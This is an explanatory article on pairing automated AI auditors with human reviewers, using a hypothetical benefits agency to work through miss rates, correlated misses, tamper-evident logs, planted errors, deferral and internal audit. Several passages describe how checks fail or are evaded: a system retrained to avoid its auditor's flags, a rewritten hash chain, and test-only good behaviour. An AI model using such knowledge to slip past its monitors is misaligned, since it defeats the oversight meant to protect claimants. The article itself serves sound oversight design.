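# Combining built-in AI auditing with human oversight: designs, evidence and limits

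## What built-in auditing and human oversight are

An organisation that lets an AI system take decisions can check the system in two ways. In a built-in audit, software attached to the system records what it does and compares the record with stated criteria. The component that makes the comparison is the automated auditor, and its signal that a case may be wrong or harmful is a flag. The organisation can also appoint human reviewers, who examine the decisions or the flags and have the power to act on what they find. A hybrid scheme uses both checks on the same system.

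For example, an AI system might decide claims for a welfare benefit by reading a claimant's form and payslips, looking up the tax record, and issuing a grant or a refusal. An automated auditor could hold back any refusal that cites an income figure missing from the file. It could also count refusals by district and flag a sudden jump, or run old claims with known answers through the system overnight. A human reviewer could sign each refusal before it takes effect, take over the claims that the auditor flags, hear appeals, or read the monthly totals and switch the system off if they show a problem.

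The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a benefits system of this kind in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS wants the system to alert a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared or when the claimant has hardship that no document proves, and to hand over the case if necessary. It warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on unless somebody has built a mechanism for handing over.

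### The parts of a built-in audit

The event log is the running record of what the system did. It can show which steps the system took, in what order, on what data and with whose approval, if its designers chose to keep those fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a log needs before anyone can reach a defensible verdict on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. The log must record actions and their context, including retries and blocked attempts, in enough detail to settle whether the agent kept to a rule and who was responsible. It also needs protection against tampering.

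In this scheme, checking a log against a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove the modest result that if the log omits a field the rule depends on, logging more events will not help. For example, if an officer must sign every refusal above a certain sum, a log with no signature field cannot be used to determine compliance, even if it has a million entries.

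They also grade logs from 0 to 3 for protection against tampering. At level 0, someone can alter an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint that ties it to its neighbours, so a later change breaks the chain. At level 3, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident record.

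A rule check tests whether the recorded facts meet fixed conditions, such as "no refusal without an income record", and can be quick. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's calls to other software and allows them, blocks them or holds them for a person. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The delay will probably carry over to other uses better than the perfect score, because the testers chose the attacks in advance. The 1.2% is a false-flag rate, the share of acceptable cases that a check flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through.

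A trained classifier is a statistical model fitted to examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It estimates how closely a new case resembles the unacceptable ones. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), a design for auditing AI agents, uses one to catch indirect violations and evasive wording that fixed rules miss. A benefits agency could fit a classifier to refusals that tribunals later overturned, but the classifier would tend to miss the kinds of error that claimants seldom appeal.

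A language-model judge, a language model that grades or questions another system's output, can assess what a text means. It could check whether the reasons in a refusal letter follow from the papers in the file, which a rule about fields could not do. Its verdicts are less consistent than a rule's. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of how AI companions describe themselves, lists weaknesses that earlier studies found. Judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers they generated themselves. Reordering the answers can reverse a verdict, and rewording that preserves the meaning can also affect it.

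The system's report on itself, such as a confidence score or a stated reason, is only its own account of how it works. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission suggests designing systems to report how confident they are in their predictions. Reviewers need to compare such reports with the log. *Where the Evidence Lives* points out that an agent's instructions and training shape its self-description before any memory of its past activity does.

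Scheduled tests run prepared cases through the system at set times to check whether its answers have changed. They cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and passing them may mean little. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars kept their emissions low during tests but not on the road.

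### Auditing, monitoring and evaluation

In a company or public body, "internal audit" traditionally refers to a department rather than software. The department independently tests the organisation's controls and reports to the board. It provides assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement that the controls exist and work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses the phrase in this sense, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of twelve AI developers a score of 0% for involving such a department. At the benefits agency, the built-in audit would flag a doubtful refusal, and the department would check whether anybody acts on the flags.

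Writers distinguish auditing from monitoring and evaluation in different ways. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an audit as a structured process that assesses past or present behaviour against standards set beforehand. Monitoring is continuing observation, with or without such a standard. Evaluation before release tests the system on chosen cases. If the agency runs last year's claims through the system before launch, it is evaluating. If it later watches the refusal rate rise from, say, 12% to 19%, it is monitoring, and if it then checks each refusal against the regulations, it is auditing.

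In practice, researchers use these terms more loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts continuous monitoring after release as a form of audit, while *Audit Cards* (2025) treats an evaluation as the test run during an audit, before or after release. A built-in audit is like monitoring in that it can run continuously, and like other audits in that it needs criteria. Vadlamani and colleagues explain that testing before release cannot replace a built-in audit because the incoming data shift, users change their behaviour in response to the system, and people find uses that the developers did not foresee.

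An automated auditor applies the criteria someone has written into it, and the choice of criteria can decide the result. American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that the two sides could reach opposite conclusions from the same data because they had defined fairness differently.

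### Human oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system performs a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, an employee who happens to notice a mistake does not count as an overseer; the organisation must assign the role and train the person for it. Software may support the overseer, and a built-in audit fits into the framework as one such aid.

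The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a person watches individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm, as when a caseworker corrects a refusal on her screen. The systemic layer deals with results in bulk. For example, developers might notice that refusals of self-employed claimants are gradually rising, and retrain the system or redesign the work around it. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The layers depend on one another, and a caseworker who cannot fix a problem escalates it to someone with more authority or expertise.

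Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. Handover means that a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means that a person recognises inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. Synergy means that people correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. Handover is enough when the benefits system flags contradictory payslips for a person to resolve. But if the system misreads a payslip and reports high confidence, someone has to detect the error to protect the claimant.

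Whatever the aim, the reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and must have the authority, the skill and a practical way to act. A flag helps with noticing but does little for a caseworker who has no time to open the file. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. These exercises tested whether the framework helps people find gaps in a plan and did not measure any reduction in harm.

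Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly, only for review after the event and for governance. They use "control" for operational measures before or during the system's use. They would therefore call it control when the caseworker stops a refusal in time, while Gaube and colleagues would call it real-time oversight.

### In, on and over the loop

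Other terms describe where the person stands in relation to the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person had to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person had to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses trained the model. The phrase has no settled meaning, which is unsurprising given these different origins.

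*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) clearly distinguishes being in the loop from being on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the system decides by default and they can prevent, modify or override the result. The paper compares being in the loop to a gate and being on the loop to a switch. For example, an officer is in the loop if a refusal letter cannot go out until she signs it. She is on the loop if the letters go out at midnight unless she stops one, even if she reads them all.

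A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The head of the benefits office is in this position if he decides which claims the system may refuse and reads the quarterly error figures. PDPC treats "over" and "on" as the same, and Baum and Laux place both periodic review and the setting of limits within "on the loop". Keeping "over" separate is useful in practice because a person who sees only totals may improve future decisions but cannot help a claimant who has already been sent a refusal.

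Each position has a weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approving every decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching for exceptions depends on people staying alert, and their attention fades. Reviewing totals reveals harm to individuals late. The same work recommends using all three positions and reserving individual approval for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people. PDPC advises organisations to weigh the probability of harm against its severity, and accepts that an online shop can recommend food without human intervention.

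Approving decisions is also different from overseeing them. Baum and Laux say an overseer must be prepared for the role and able to monitor consciously and intervene. An officer who clicks "approve" on every refusal without judging it is in the loop but is not overseeing the process. Manheim and Homewood call this a veneer over an automated process. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer when the officer who runs the process is also the only plausible overseer.

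### Why combine them, and why doubt the combination

The argument for a hybrid scheme starts with the volume of AI outputs. In *AI auditing AI*, an opinion piece on AI in government, Shark argues that AI systems have become too complex and too fast for people to check unaided, but that software can examine millions of outputs and flag problems as they arise. People would set the standards and make the final decisions. PDPC likewise recommends automated monitoring to scale human oversight, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) predicts that it will free people from repetitive supervision for higher-value judgements. At the benefits agency, software could compare every refusal with the file. A caseworker could learn that a claimant's papers are missing because of a house fire, use her authority to pay the claim anyway, and answer for that decision before a tribunal.

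This division of labour is plausible, but these arguments offer little further support for it. Shark's claim that an AI auditor does not overlook details also fits poorly with the known biases of language-model judges. He concedes that auditing one AI with another raises the question of who audits the auditor, and that two models trained on similar data may have the same blind spots. The two checks would then tend to overlook the same cases (correlated misses).

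Adding a person does not necessarily break the correlation, because each check may repeat the other's errors. A reviewer who opens only the claims the auditor flags will never see the wrongful refusals it passed. An auditor fitted to reviewers' past decisions will tend to reproduce their mistakes. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to overlook what the software did not flag. EDPS quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that hybrid systems can easily produce "the worst of both worlds", in which people slow the software down and its inflexibility impairs their ability to judge a case in context.

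Even overseers who check a system may depend on it, because it can shape their judgement. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. Her sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come to follow the system's predictions. She can still override an alert, but her judgement in doing so is no longer wholly independent of the system.

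## How the two can be combined, and what the arithmetic predicts

Suppose the benefits agency's AI system drafts a decision on every claim. An automated auditor and a caseworker can each check the draft, but the agency must decide which checks first, whether each sees the other's findings, and which can hold back the decision letter. The five designs below differ on these points.

### Five designs

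In a flag-and-review design, the auditor checks every draft against its criteria, releases those that pass and holds the rest for a caseworker, who releases, corrects or overturns each one. Nobody can stop an unflagged refusal before it goes out. If the auditor flags a letter without holding it, the caseworker can only repair the damage afterwards. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide by staff of the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends sending a case to a person whenever an automated score falls below a set level, and deciding in advance who receives the case and how soon that person must respond. It gives no data on how well this works.

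Under universal approval, a caseworker signs every decision and can see the auditor's result on her screen when she does. She can stop any refusal, including one the auditor passed. The auditor only advises her, unless the agency also gives it the power to block. She forms her own opinion if she reads the file before seeing the audit result, but if she sees a green tick first, she may read the file looking for reasons to agree with it.

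Software can also check a decision that a person has already made. The caseworker reads the AI system's draft, decides and presses "issue". The auditing software then compares her decision with the file and returns it to her if, say, the letter cites income that appears nowhere in the papers. If the software can block the letter, either she or the software can stop a refusal. If it can only warn her, she makes the final decision and may dismiss the warning. The agency should record her reasons, since some warnings will be false and others correct.

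When the system acts without waiting for approval, people can audit its log later, usually by sampling it. Nobody can stop a refusal in time, but the agency can reverse it, compensate the claimant, and correct the system or switch it off before it decides more claims. Sampling the log therefore suits decisions that the agency can undo. Badagi and colleagues say that to reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved and the latest test results for those instructions. They add that an organisation must build in this record-keeping from the start.

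In the last design, the agency tests the others by planting known errors among the real claims and counting how many the auditor flags and how many the caseworkers stop. Planting errors does not itself stop any real refusals, and someone must intercept every planted case that gets through before it has any effect.

The design also limits what an agency can fairly expect of its reviewers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements can fail in ways the person cannot control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat. Under flag-and-review, for example, an agency cannot fairly blame a caseworker for a refusal that the auditor never flagged for her review.

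### How a hash-chained log reveals alteration

A later audit is worth little if somebody can rewrite the log first. The fingerprints that link the entries of a tamper-evident log come from a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short value of fixed length. In practice nobody can find a second record that gives the same value. In a hash chain, software computes the value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

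hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose a manager later changes the income figure in entry 5,000. The stored value for that entry no longer matches its contents, which breaks the chain. He could hide the change by recomputing every value from entry 5,000 onwards, which would make the chain consistent again. The change can then be detected only if someone outside his control kept a copy of the chain's final value from before the change, because the rewritten chain will end in a different value.

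In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that the computer keeping the log may falsify it. Auditors require it to prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw earlier. Checking a simple chain can mean recomputing every value between two points. Crosby and Wallach arrange the values in a tree instead, so the work grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries and takes roughly 17 steps for 100,000 entries. Their system handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second.

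The guarantee covers only events that the computer logged before an attacker took it over, and Crosby and Wallach assume that the programs sending events are trustworthy. If the AI system writes "income verified" without verifying anything, the chain will preserve the false entry.

### A worked example

A simple calculation illustrates the flag-and-review design. Suppose the system decides 100,000 claims and 500 of the decisions are harmful, for instance because they refuse people who qualify. The auditor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-flag rate of 2%.

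| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,440 flags, 450 are correct, so precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, is only 18%. Precision is this low even though the auditor flags 90% of harmful decisions and only 2% of acceptable ones, because acceptable decisions are far more common. False flags therefore outnumber correct ones by more than four to one.

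A reviewer who recognises 80% of the harmful decisions put before her stops 360. Another 140 pass, 90 because she misjudges them and 50 because she never sees them. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the work takes 203 hours, or about five weeks for one full-time employee.

If she has time for only 1,000 flags and takes them in random order, she sees about 184 harmful decisions and stops about 148 of them. That leaves 1,440 flags unread. If the agency sends those letters when a deadline expires, about 352 harmful decisions reach claimants in total. If it keeps them on hold, about 1,170 claimants with acceptable decisions wait unnecessarily. Reviewing the most suspicious cases first would help if the auditor's scores correlate well with harm. At best, all 450 flagged harmful decisions would be among the first 1,000 flags, and she would stop 360 in 83 hours.

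### What a sample can reveal

The 50 harmful decisions among the 97,560 unflagged ones are harder to find. Badagi and colleagues recommend that people regularly review a representative sample of all outputs, regardless of their automated scores, to catch the kinds of failure the tests do not yet cover. This is sensible, but a modest sample reveals little about rare errors.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of the 97,560 unflagged decisions at random and makes no mistakes. Each of the 50 unflagged harmful decisions has about a 1% chance of being in her sample, so the probability that she finds none is (1 − 1,000/97,560)⁵⁰, or about 60%. If she recognises only 80% of the harmful decisions she reads, that probability rises to about 66%.

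When a check of n cases finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 1,000 cases the limit is 0.3%, or about 293 harmful decisions among the unflagged claims. The agency could therefore truthfully report that its reviewer found no errors even if the auditor was missing almost six times as many harmful decisions as the agency supposed.

She would have to check about 5,700 decisions to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50. That would take roughly 475 hours, more than twice as long as reading every flag. The agency could find more errors for the same effort by concentrating the sample on claims where it expects them, such as those from self-employed people. It would then have to correct for the uneven sampling before estimating the overall error rate.

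### Series, parallel and correlated misses

In flag-and-review, the reviewer sees only what the auditor holds, so the scheme stops a harmful decision only if both catch it. It stops 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of harmful decisions, fewer than the auditor would stop if it could block letters by itself. The reviewer helps by releasing acceptable decisions that the auditor held. If she wrongly overturns 5% of the acceptable ones she sees, the scheme wrongly stops about 100 decisions instead of 1,990.

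In a parallel arrangement, both checks examine every decision and either can stop it, so a harmful decision passes only when both miss it. Universal approval works this way if the auditor can also block decisions. If the auditor misses 10%, the reviewer misses 20% and their misses are independent, 2% of harmful decisions pass, or 10 of the 500 instead of 140. But the reviewer must read all 100,000 files, which takes 8,333 hours. Each check also adds its own wrong stops, so with the same error rates, the parallel scheme wrongly stops about 6,870 acceptable decisions.

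The 2% figure depends on independence. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, then:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂))

The correlation is zero when a miss by one check doesn't change the chance that the other misses, and it rises as the two checks miss more of the same decisions. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, the square root is 0.12. At r = 0.3, an illustrative value, the probability that both miss is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 5.6%, so 28 harmful decisions pass instead of 10. With these miss rates, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.67, at which point the reviewer misses everything the auditor misses and the parallel scheme catches no more harmful decisions than the auditor alone.

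Misses can be correlated even if the reviewer never learns what the auditor found. Suppose 80% of harmful decisions are easy to recognise and 20% are hard. The auditor misses none of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, so it misses 10% overall. The reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Their misses are independent within each group. Yet both miss the same 8% of all harmful decisions (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8), four times the 2% expected if their misses were independent overall, and the correlation is 0.5.

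Separating the two checks is therefore not enough to make them independent. If the file contains a forged payslip, the auditor and the caseworker may both miss the forgery, even when they work separately. Calling the employer would probably expose it more reliably than reading the same document again.

Correlation also makes it risky to judge reviewers by their work on flagged decisions. At r = 0.3, a reviewer who misses 20% of all harmful decisions misses 16% of those the auditor catches and 56% of those it misses. An agency that tested her only on flagged decisions would measure a 16% miss rate and might expect the same rate on unflagged ones.

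### Planted errors

The agency can measure the miss rates assumed in the calculations above by planting errors. It takes real claims with correct decisions, introduces one error into each, and returns them to the stream. It then records where each error stops. Suppose it plants 100 errors, the auditor flags 90, and the reviewer stops 72. These counts show how well the whole scheme worked and how much each check contributed.

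A test with 100 planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share that is stopped. If 72 are stopped, the 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 80%. At those rates, between 100 and 185 of the 500 harmful decisions in the worked example would get through. The agency would need about 400 planted errors to halve the width of the interval.

Estimating the correlation is even harder, because the reviewer must also be shown planted errors that the auditor missed, and there may be only ten of these in every 100. If she misses six of the ten, the 95% interval for her miss rate on such errors runs from about 31% to 83%. It would be more efficient to test the auditor on a large batch of prepared errors first, then give the reviewer many of the ones it missed.

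The design of each planted case matters too. Badagi and colleagues describe a method for testing whether one AI agent passes the right information to another. The tester prepares a complete version of the information and a version with one element missing or corrupted, making sure that the two have different correct outputs. A benefits agency could apply this method by planting two claims that differ only in one payslip. If the reviewer treats both alike, the agency knows she overlooked the difference in the payslip.

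These intervals account only for chance. They assume that the planted errors resemble real ones and that the outcomes are independent. If one tired reviewer handled all 100, or if all the errors were of a kind she had learned to recognise as tests, the true uncertainty would be larger. Planted errors also miss the same things that scheduled tests miss, so the agency should also keep sampling real decisions.

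### Signal detection and the choice of threshold

Miss rates and false-flag rates depend partly on the checker's threshold. An auditor that produces a score raises a flag when the score exceeds a set level, and a reviewer intervenes when she has enough evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the reviewer's task with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell errors from acceptable outputs (sensitivity) from how readily they report an error on given evidence (response bias). They apply it to both inaccurate and unfair outputs, though someone must first choose the standard for what counts as unfair.

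The usual measures come from the hit rate H, the share of errors that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of acceptable cases that she reports wrongly. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the person discriminates better, and a higher c means that she demands more evidence before she reports an error. For example, a reviewer who recognises 80% of harmful decisions and wrongly overturns 5% of acceptable ones has a d′ of about 2.5. With the same d′ but a stricter criterion, she would recognise only 60% and wrongly overturn 1.3%. Because her ability would be unchanged, more training in spotting errors might be the wrong remedy, and the agency might do better to ask why she had become reluctant to intervene. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat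 monitoring as signal detection, say that the perceived negative consequences of errors and of interventions influence a reviewer's judgement. They also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* gives the example of software that checks pills before a pharmacist dispenses them. A false alarm causes a minor disruption, while a miss could give a patient the wrong drug, so the software should flag freely. If a false alarm is λ times as bad as a miss, a checker that acts on its own minimizes expected loss by stopping a case when the probability of harm exceeds λ/(1+λ). *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used a λ of 0.057 for bank fraud,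 which makes one missed fraud as bad as about 17.5 wrongly rejected applications. The checker should then reject an application when the probability of fraud exceeds 5.4%.

That rule does not account for the reviewer's time. Suppose the agency in the worked example lowers the auditor's threshold so that it misses 5% of harmful decisions instead of 10%. If the auditor is no better at telling harmful decisions from harmless ones, its false-flag rate rises from 2% to about 4.5%, and it raises about 4,950 flags with a precision of 9.6%. A reviewer who reads them all stops 380 harmful decisions instead of 360, but she needs 413 hours instead of 203. The extra 20 take more than ten hours of review each, compared with an average of 34 minutes for the first 360.

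If she has time to review only 1,000 flags in random order, the lower threshold reduces the number of harmful decisions she stops from 148 to about 77, because a smaller share of the flags mark harmful decisions. An agency that wants a more sensitive auditor should therefore add reviewers or rank the flags by score.

How the AI's advice is displayed can also shift a person's threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those without help, and the shift was largest when the recommendation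 came with an explanation. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation produced no significant shift. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to caseworkers. But the experiment shows that an agency could change the mix of its reviewers' errors by redesigning a screen, and would not notice if it tracked only accuracy.

### Learning to defer

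A threshold on the auditor's score sends people the cases that look bad, whether or not people will judge them better than the auditor. Learning to defer means training a system to hand over the cases that a person is more likely to get right than the system is.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the problem with two functions. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides whether the classifier or a human expert should settle the case. Training tries to minimise the expected error of the two together:

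L = E[1(model wrong) × 1(model decides) + 1(expert wrong) × 1(expert decides)]

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The best rule is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's most likely answer. Suppose the benefits system assigns a probability of 85% to its answer on a student's claim, and caseworkers get 90% of such claims right. The system should hand the claim over. If it assigns only 60% to its answer on a claim with foreign income, but caseworkers get half of those right, it should keep the claim. A fixed confidence threshold between 60% and 85% would keep the student's claim and hand over the one with foreign income.

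Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the two functions together. A simple model fitted to every kind of case may fit none of them well, but if experts take the cases they handle well, the model can be fitted more closely to the rest. Alves and colleagues train the two functions separately. They object that a jointly trained model will be weakest on the cases it was trained to hand over, and will fail badly when the experts are away and it has to decide those cases itself. Their objection seems the stronger argument for an agency whose staffing changes from day to day, even if separate training loses some accuracy when everyone is at work.

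Alves and colleagues developed a method that resembles the flag-and-review design. An alert model screens bank account applications and flags the suspicious ones. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each flagged application correctly, and a solver assigns the alerts to maximise the number of correct decisions without exceeding any analyst's capacity. They tested the method on a public dataset of a million synthetic applications modelled on real ones, with a fraud rate of 1.1%. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

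The nine analysts were simulated, however. The researchers generated the analysts' decisions by changing the correct answers with a probability that varied from case to case. In one scenario, the analysts caught nine of the about 11 frauds in 100 alerts, but also rejected 25 legitimate applications. The study is therefore good evidence that sharing out the alerts well can help if analysts have stable, predictable strengths, but it cannot show whether real analysts have them.

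Most research is further from practice than this. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that the typical study pairs one model with one person and uses a deferral rule learned from past data, which isn't updated during the work. Deferral also leaves each case with a single decision-maker. When the system is confident but wrong, it keeps the case, and the agency still needs a separate audit to find the error.

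### Where the assumptions fail

In the worked example, the reviewer's recognition rate stays at 80% from the first flag to the last. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise deferral methods for also assuming constant human performance. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. In their model, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve as cases accumulate. One of their example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. A system trained with such curves hands over fewer cases as the person tires, and it performed better than methods that assume constant performance. But the people were again simulated, with the fatigue built in, and the model assumes that they recover fully overnight.

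If the reviewer in the worked example recognises 80% of harmful decisions in the first half of the queue and 60% in the second, she stops 315 instead of 360.

Signal detection analysis helps identify which aspects of performance decline over time. McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, compared the first and last four minutes of an online task that required sustained attention. By the end, people were less willing to report a signal and had more lapses of attention. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their sensitivity had changed. If reviewers behave the same way, shorter shifts may help them more than clearer evidence.

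The arithmetic also uses the same 80% recognition rate for a full caseload, where one decision in 200 is harmful, as for a queue where almost one in five is. A reviewer who reads dozens of acceptable files in a row may come to expect the next one to be acceptable. The estimate that 10 harmful decisions would get through a parallel scheme is therefore optimistic, even before accounting for any correlation between errors.

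The auditor's error rates can also change. Badagi and colleagues point out that companies that host language models sometimes update them without notice, so the same instructions start to produce different results. They recommend running tests at least daily and investigating when a score falls by more than 5% within a week. If an agency measured its auditor's miss rate in January, the figure may no longer apply in June because the model may have changed.

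A system that learns from the auditor's flags creates a more awkward problem. Suppose the agency retrains its AI system to avoid whatever the auditor flags, and this removes 90% of the harmful decisions that the auditor can recognise but none of the others. Harmful decisions fall from 500 to 95, of which the auditor can recognise 45. It misses the other 50, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 53% although nobody has changed the auditor. Precision falls to about 2%, and the reviewer spends nearly all her time on false alarms. If the agency reuses its old planted errors, the auditor will still catch 90% of them, because they resemble the mistakes the system used to make. To discover the change, the agency would have to sample unflagged decisions and plant errors like the ones it finds there.

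## What established auditing practice offers

An agency that combines automated checks with human reviewers needs someone to check that the combination still works, because its automated auditor could start missing half the harmful decisions without anyone noticing. Companies and public bodies have long had the same problem with ordinary controls, such as payment approval. They usually address it by separating the people who run a control from the people who test it.

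### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association, publishes the best-known version of this separation, the Three Lines Model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) describes the three lines. The first provides the organisation's products or services and is ultimately responsible for managing the risks. The second supports the first with specialist knowledge, and also monitors and challenges it. The third, internal audit, stays out of operations and gives the board independent assurance. External auditors and regulators are outside the organisation and even more independent.

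At the benefits agency, the caseworkers, their managers and the engineers who run the AI system form the first line. A risk team forms the second, and might set the highest acceptable miss rate, watch the monthly figures and ask why one office overturns so few refusals. The internal audit department is the third line, and tests whether caseworkers really examine the flags and whether the risk team's figures are correct. Despite its name, the built-in audit belongs to the first or second line because it is part of how the agency makes decisions, so someone in the third line still has to test it.

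Internal audit reports to the board because the board depends on others for its information. Schuett points out that non-executive directors work part-time and hear mostly from executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how far it can trust that report.

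Most listed companies have adopted the model, according to Schuett, although it has its critics. It works badly when the lines are not kept separate. If the agency asks its audit department to run the nightly checks on refusals, the department will have to audit its own work. More checking is not always better. Directors who receive separate reports from compliance, quality control and two sets of auditors can suffer "assurance fatigue" and still overlook a risk that nobody covered, so Schuett recommends coordinating the reports.

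### One audit, from risk to verified repair

Gomez and colleagues set out the stages of a risk-based audit in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, following the IIA's standards. The agency can use the same stages to test its human-review step. The agency's figures below are invented.

The auditors start with the agency's aims and rules, then list its risks and rate each by likelihood and impact. One of the highest-rated risks is that a wrongful refusal reaches a claimant. They trace how this could happen. The AI system might misread a payslip, the automated auditor might flag the refusal, and a caseworker might release the letter anyway. Every point where a check should have stopped the error is a candidate for an audit. The chief audit executive prioritizes the areas with the most risk left after existing controls, and the board approves the audit plan.

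This audit covers all flagged refusals from January to June and follows each one from the flag to the letter. It excludes unflagged refusals, so even if the result were perfect, the board would learn nothing about the errors the automated auditor missed.

During fieldwork, the auditors examine whether the control could work as designed and whether it worked in practice. To assess the design, they read the procedure and check that caseworkers can see the whole file and overturn a refusal on their own authority. They also find that each caseworker must clear 120 flags a day, which allows four minutes per flag.

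To test how the review works in practice, the auditors draw 60 flagged refusals at random and look them up in the event log. In 14 cases, or 23%, the caseworker released the letter without opening the file. The 95% interval runs from roughly 14% to 35%, so chance alone cannot explain the result. The auditors also plant 40 wrongful refusals in the queue and arrange to intercept the letters. Caseworkers stop 18 of the 40. In interviews, several caseworkers say that most flags turn out to be false and that they would miss their target if they opened every file.

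An audit finding records the problem, its effect, a recommendation, the managers' response, and who will act by when. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, a company's incident logs were missing conversations that investigators needed, because a routine rule had deleted them. The suggested fix was to keep flagged sessions longer, perhaps for 90 days. At the agency, the auditors recommend dropping the daily target, and the head of claims agrees to do so by September.

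After the head of claims announces that the target has gone, the auditors must test whether caseworkers' checking has improved before they can close the finding. In December, they draw 60 new cases and find that caseworkers opened the file in every one. By the rule of three, the true share of unopened files could still be as high as 5%. Since people can open a file without reading it, the auditors also plant 40 new errors. Caseworkers catch 30, a clear improvement on the earlier 18, but miss a quarter. Whether the auditors can close the finding depends on the miss rate that the agency decided beforehand to accept. If the agency never set one, the auditors have no standard for judging the result.

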